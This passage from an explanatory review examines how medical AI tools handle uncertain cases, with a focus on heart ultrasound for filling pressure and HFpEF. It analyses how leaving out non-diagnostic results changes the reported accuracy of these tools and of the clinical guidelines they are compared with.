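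The radiologists could still read the examinations labelled normal, and they found 20 cancers among the 154,891 such examinations in the software group. The researchers calculated that if nobody had read these examinations, detection would still have been 16.7% higher and recalls 15.0% lower than without the software, but they did not test this in a trial.

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) reports less encouraging results on 324 chest X-rays with real radiologists' readings. The software alone was right 92.0% of the time, the radiologists 91.9%, and a program that chose between them for each case 92.0%. Accuracy rose to 97.5% when the program could also choose a radiologist who had seen the software's opinion, but the program did equally well when its only input was which of 14 conditions was in question. Much of the gain may therefore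 come from knowing which reader is best at each condition rather than from recognising difficult patients.

Doctors can also hand uncertain cases to the software. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* replaced the radiologist's opinion with the software's when the radiologist was uncertain. The AUC rose from 0.830 to 0.843, still below the 0.859 of the software alone.

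Studies on stored readings assume that a clinician who is told "the software has no answer" decides as if there were no software. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 American clinicians. Each judged nine written cases of patients in hospital with acute breathing failure, which can have three causes that need different treatments. The first three cases came without software. For the other six, one group saw all the software's predictions, and the other saw "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide what to withhold, so the abstention was almost perfect, and only about 11% of the withheld predictions were right. The table covers only decisions on cases where the software's prediction qualified for withholding.

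| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Unnecessary treatment | Missed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The software's predictions, mostly wrong | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A notice that the software deferred | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its original level, but clinicians still left more patients untreated than they did without software. They may have taken the notice as a sign that the condition was absent, although they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites this result as evidence that deferral moves error without removing it.

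The study used an online survey, and the cases without software always came first. Missed treatment rose 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and two points among those who had, so experience may help. But the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to separate these effects. If clinicians in screening react the same way, the sensitivity researchers calculate from stored readings is too high.

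## Removing the indeterminate category from heart ultrasound

SweetDeep's developers added a third answer to a yes-or-no test. Heart researchers are trying to remove the third answer from heart ultrasound, because the standard rules for reading the scans leave many patients without a clear result. An AI model can give all of these patients an answer, but this helps only if enough of the new answers are right.

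### Why the guideline leaves patients indeterminate

The left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, has to relax and refill after every beat. A stiff ventricle fills only under raised pressure, which can cause breathlessness. About half of all heart failure is heart failure with preserved ejection fraction (HFpEF), in which the ventricle still pumps out a normal share of its blood but fills poorly.

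The reference standard for filling pressure is measurement with a catheter in the heart or the lung artery, which is too costly and risky for routine use. Doctors therefore estimate the pressure from ultrasound. A 2016 guideline from American and European heart-imaging societies combines several measurements, such as the speed of the blood entering the ventricle and the size of the chamber that feeds it, and gives each a fixed cut-off. The result is indeterminate if measurements are missing or contradict each other.

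*Artificial Intelligence–Based Echocardiographic Assessment of Diastolic Dysfunction* (Murray, Temperley and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies of AI for this task. Five mainly compared the AI with catheter measurements, and four of those report how many patients the guideline left indeterminate. Pandey led one of the four (2021) and Gruca another (2023). The other two are *Evaluation of diastolic function* (Khan, Inoue and colleagues, 2026) and *Explainable machine learning for estimation of elevated left ventricular filling pressure* (Nakamura, Kagiyama and colleagues, 2025), a conference abstract followed by a full paper in 2026.

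| Study | Patients | Indeterminate by the 2016 guideline | The AI's result among the indeterminate patients, as given in the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey | 84 with a catheter measurement | 17.9% | No separate figure |
| Pandey | 518 from a drug trial | 42.5% | No separate figure |
| Gruca | 194 | 19.1% | "Retained performance", without a figure |
| Khan | 250 | 13% | No separate figure |
| Nakamura | 335 from a hospital not used in training | 42.7% | AUC 0.84 |

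The AI models left nobody indeterminate in any of these groups because they are designed to classify everyone. A coin toss would also leave nobody indeterminate, so the important results are in the last column.

### One guideline, two scores

In Pandey's 84 patients, the AI had an AUC of 0.88 and the guideline had an AUC of 0.67. Among the patients the guideline could classify, the AUCs were 0.89 and 0.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Murray and colleagues conclude that AI is most useful for patients the guideline cannot classify. They may be right, but the size of the AI's advantage depended on a statistical choice.

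Because an AUC measures ranking, researchers must decide where an indeterminate result belongs. The 2021 analysis ranked it lowest, below a normal result. Tokodi, Kagiyama and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence-Driven Echocardiographic Assessment of Diastolic Function*, come from the same research group and reanalysed 83 of the 84 patients. These counts are calculated from their published percentages:

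| Guideline's verdict on filling pressure | Raised by catheter | Normal by catheter | Share raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| Indeterminate | 6 | 10 | 38% |
| Normal | 4 | 41 | 9% |

An indeterminate patient was four times as likely to have raised pressure as one with a normal result. Ranking the indeterminate patients lowest gives the guideline an AUC of 0.67, and ranking them between normal and raised, where they belong, gives 0.81. Tokodi and colleagues estimated the order from the data and got 0.812 for the guideline and 0.879 for the AI, a difference that could be chance (P = 0.138). Their method slightly favours the guideline because it chooses the order using the same patients it scores. Even so, most of the AI's original lead came from treating "indeterminate" as the healthiest result.

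### Results among the patients the guideline could not classify

The best evidence comes from Nakamura and colleagues' study. In its full group of 956 patients, 34.1% of those with indeterminate results had raised pressure, compared with 31.0% of all patients, so doctors learned almost nothing about a patient's pressure from an indeterminate result. The AI's AUC of 0.84 in these patients (interval 0.78 to 0.91) is a real gain, and it was measured on data from a hospital that had supplied none for training.

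However, an AUC doesn't show how many of the new answers were wrong. The model had a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 79% across all 335 test patients. If both held among the estimated 143 indeterminate patients, the model would have given about 31 of them a wrong answer.

Khan and colleagues tested eight machine-learning models on 250 patients from six hospitals. The models classified every patient, with accuracies of 82% to 86%. The guideline was right for 81% of the patients it classified, but it left 13%, about 32 people, unclassified. The paper does not report the models' accuracy for this group, and it cannot be calculated from their overall accuracy. For example, the model with 86% accuracy made 35 errors. It could have been wrong about half of the 32 and still reached 86% by being right about 91% of the others.

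The models may well be less accurate in this group. The guideline had failed on these patients because measurements were missing. For seven of the eight models, Khan and colleagues replaced each missing value with the one at which raised and normal pressure were equally likely, and they acknowledge that classifying everyone this way may have reduced accuracy somewhat. Most of the models also found fewer than half of the patients with raised pressure among those whose ventricle pumped normally, the group in which doctors look for HFpEF.

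In Gruca's study, an index based on how the left atrium stretches during each heartbeat was right for 153 of 194 patients (79%) when it had to classify everyone. The researchers then withheld the answer for the 37 patients with the least clear scores, to match the number the guideline had left indeterminate, and accuracy among the other 157 rose to 87%. That is about 137 right answers, so the index had been right for only 16 or 17 of the 37, no better than a coin toss. These 37 were not necessarily the same patients the guideline had failed to classify.

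A study led by Jiang used the guideline's own verdicts as the reference standard, so it had to leave out indeterminate patients when measuring accuracy. It reported an AUC of 0.99 for the remaining patients. Its score later labelled 68.7% of the indeterminate patients abnormal, but without a catheter measurement or a record of later illness, nobody can say how many of those labels were right.

Even the catheter studies cover a selected group, because they include only patients whose doctors thought the measurement was worth making. Most studies in the review also excluded patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that often makes the guideline's result indeterminate.

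### Forcing an answer for 200 patients

Suppose the guideline classifies 800 of 1,000 patients and is right about 680 of them (85%). Of the 200 indeterminate patients, 60 have raised pressure. Software now classifies all 200.

| Sensitivity and specificity among the 200 | Missed patients | False alarms | New errors | Accuracy among all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 14 | 20 | 86% |
| 75% | 15 | 35 | 50 | 83% |
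| 50% | 30 | 70 | 100 | 78% |

All three versions cut the indeterminate rate from 20% to zero. The last version does no better than chance on the 200 patients who were previously indeterminate, but overall accuracy falls by only seven points because that figure also includes the other 800 patients.

Whether the answers are worth having depends on what would otherwise happen to the 200. Suppose that a missed patient is as bad as five catheter tests and a false alarm as bad as two, and that the catheter is always right. The harm of each policy, measured in catheter tests, is then:

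| Policy for the 200 | Harm |
|---|---|
| Software at 90% | 6 × 5 + 14 × 2 = 58 |
| Software at 75% | 15 × 5 + 35 × 2 = 145 |
| Software at 50% | 30 × 5 + 70 × 2 = 290 |
| A catheter test for everyone | 200 |
| No further test, everyone treated as normal | 60 × 5 = 300 |

On these assumptions, the software is better than testing everyone if it is right about at least 66% of the patients. But if another test, such as an ultrasound scan during exercise, were just as reliable and did a quarter of the harm, testing everyone would do only 50 units of harm, and the software would need to be right about at least 91% of them. A clinic that already sends indeterminate patients home has much more to gain from mediocre software than one that tests them.

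### Fewer indeterminate results without AI

Changing the rules can also shrink the indeterminate category. *New algorithm for estimating left ventricular filling pressure*, a study of 951 patients referred for a catheter test, aimed to reduce indeterminate results, as does the American society's 2025 guideline. Tokodi and colleagues compared the 2016 and 2025 guidelines, and their own AI, in three groups of patients. With the 2025 guideline, indeterminate results fell from 20% to 2% in one group, from 19% to 2% in another and from 30% to 9% in the third.

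Diagnosis did not clearly improve. For the 83 American patients, the published percentages give:

| Guideline | Right | Missed | False alarms | Indeterminate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 56 | 4 | 7 | 16 | 0.812 |
| 2025 | 66 | 6 | 9 | 2 | 0.822 |

The 2025 guideline classified ten more patients correctly and four more incorrectly. Under the harms assumed above, the four extra errors, two missed patients and two false alarms, do as much harm as 14 catheter tests. The new rules would have avoided that many tests if every indeterminate patient had been given one.

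The largest group, 5,450 older Americans, had no catheter measurements, so Tokodi and colleagues used death or hospital admission for heart failure over about six and a half years as the outcome. They used the C-index, which works much like an AUC, to measure how well each method ranked people by risk. It was 0.638 for the 2016 guideline, 0.602 for the 2025 guideline and 0.676 for the AI. The 124 people whose pressure was still indeterminate under the 2025 rules had about five times the event rate of people with normal results, and at least as high a rate as people with raised pressure. Age and other illnesses explained much of this, but a doctor would still have been badly wrong to assume that people with indeterminate results were probably fine.

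These comparisons may understate how well the guidelines perform. Many patients lacked measurements that the 2025 rules require, and a score with many possible values has an advantage over four or five categories in ranking patients. Rutgers University owns the AI model and has licensed it to a company that one of the researchers co-founded.

The model's output also cannot serve as a probability of raised pressure. The best cut-off in the American group was 0.99957. In the Japanese group, the researchers instead called the top 32.5% of scores positive, which put the cut-off at 0.98612. A doctor could not apply that rule to a single patient without the scores of many others. None of the 14 studies in Murray and colleagues' review reported calibration.

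### Software that still declines to answer

EchoGo Heart Failure, from the British company Ultromics, analyzes a single ultrasound video for HFpEF and can return a non-diagnostic result. FDA cleared the first version in November 2022. *Automated Echocardiographic Detection of Heart Failure With Preserved Ejection Fraction* (Akerman, Porumb and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of the software on 646 patients with HFpEF and 638 without. The reference standard was the treating doctors' diagnosis and the ultrasound report, not a catheter measurement.

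| EchoGo's output | HFpEF | No HFpEF |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests HFpEF | 535 | 105 |
| Non-diagnostic | 37 | 57 |
| Does not suggest HFpEF | 74 | 476 |

The published sensitivity of 87.8% and specificity of 81.9% exclude the 94 non-diagnostic patients (7.3%). Counting these patients as errors lowers sensitivity to 82.8% and specificity to 74.6%. Both are still above the benchmarks of 74% and 65% that the researchers had set from earlier studies, so including these patients does not overturn the result. If they were counted as positive instead, on the assumption that doctors would send them for more tests, sensitivity would be 88.5% and specificity 74.6%.

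As with SweetDeep's band, the developers capped the share of withheld answers at 10%, so the 7.3% partly reflects their choice. The result also depends on the clip. A second clip gave an answer for seven of the 12 patients whose first clip was non-diagnostic, much as retaking photographs reduced non-diagnostic results in the eye trial. But six of the 65 patients who got an answer from both clips got opposite answers.

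Akerman and colleagues also report what happened to patients whom an existing method could not classify, which few of the other studies do. HFA-PEFF, a European score that combines ultrasound with blood tests, was indeterminate for 701 of the 1,284. Ultromics' *EchoGo Heart Failure*, the product's web page, advertises that the software can "reclassify >73% of non-diagnostic results". The full breakdown is:

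| EchoGo's result for the 701 | HFpEF (406) | No HFpEF (295) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 331 | 184 | 515 (73.5%) |
| Wrong | 48 | 74 | 122 (17.4%) |
| Non-diagnostic | 27 | 37 | 64 (9.1%) |

The 73% is thus the share of patients the software classified correctly, which is a better claim than the slogan suggests, but one patient in six got a wrong answer. Specificity among those who got an answer was 71.3%, about ten points lower than in the whole study. HFpEF was also far more common in the study than in most clinics. Among the 701, 82% of positive results were correct, but only 43% would be if 20% of such patients had the disease. The web page calls the study independent, although Ultromics helped to fund it and employed 11 of its 19 authors.

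Version 2.0, which the FDA cleared in September 2024, has a similar rate. Innolitics' *AI/ML, Software as a Medical Device, Real-World Evidence* reproduces the FDA summary, which reports that 7.4% of 1,578 patients received no classification. Excluding those patients, sensitivity was 90.3% and specificity 86.1%. The summary does not give separate non-classification rates for patients with and without the disease. If the rates were equal, counting unclassified patients as errors would lower sensitivity to about 84% and specificity to about 80%. For Ultromics' similar program for amyloidosis, a disease in which abnormal protein builds up in the heart, Innolitics' *EchoGo Amyloidosis (1.0)* lists a non-classification rate of 14.0%.

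Leaving patients out matters more in small studies. In *Association of a Novel Echocardiographic Artificial Intelligence Model With Invasive Hemodynamics*, Hamid, Akerman and colleagues (2026) ran version 2.0 on 29 patients with HFpEF confirmed by a catheter test during exercise. The software called 19 positive and three negative and was uncertain about seven. The paper reports an accuracy of 86%, which is 19 of 22 and excludes the seven uncertain results. The software detected HFpEF in 66% of all 29 patients.

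The paper also reports 100% accuracy in nine patients whose pressure was normal at rest and rose only during exercise. These are the patients an ordinary scan is most likely to miss, but the other percentages imply that the software gave an answer for only five of them. A standard clinical score did worse overall, with seven positive results, one negative and 21 indeterminate, so EchoGo still looks useful. But every patient in the study had HFpEF, so the study can't be used to estimate how many false alarms came with the extra detections.

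Automation can also leave more scans without a result. In *Artificial intelligence fully automated analysis of handheld echocardiography*, a study of 867 patients with suspected heart failure, software could measure the ventricle's pumping function in 61% of scans from a handheld device, while human readers could measure it in 76%.

### The figures behind "fewer inconclusive results"

A claim of this kind needs the following figures:

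1. The number of inconclusive results under the old method and the new one in the same patients, with missing measurements separated from contradictory ones.
2. The true status of the patients whom the old method could not classify, from a catheter measurement, later illness or another reference that does not depend on the old method.
3. The new method's right answers, missed cases, false alarms and remaining non-diagnostic results among those patients, as counts and with confidence intervals for the rates.
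4. What doctors did with such patients before, since the new errors may replace further tests, or may replace sending people home.

The breakdown of the 701 patients gives most of the first three for EchoGo and the HFA-PEFF score. The fourth is still missing because no study in Murray and colleagues' review followed patients whose care depended on the AI's result.
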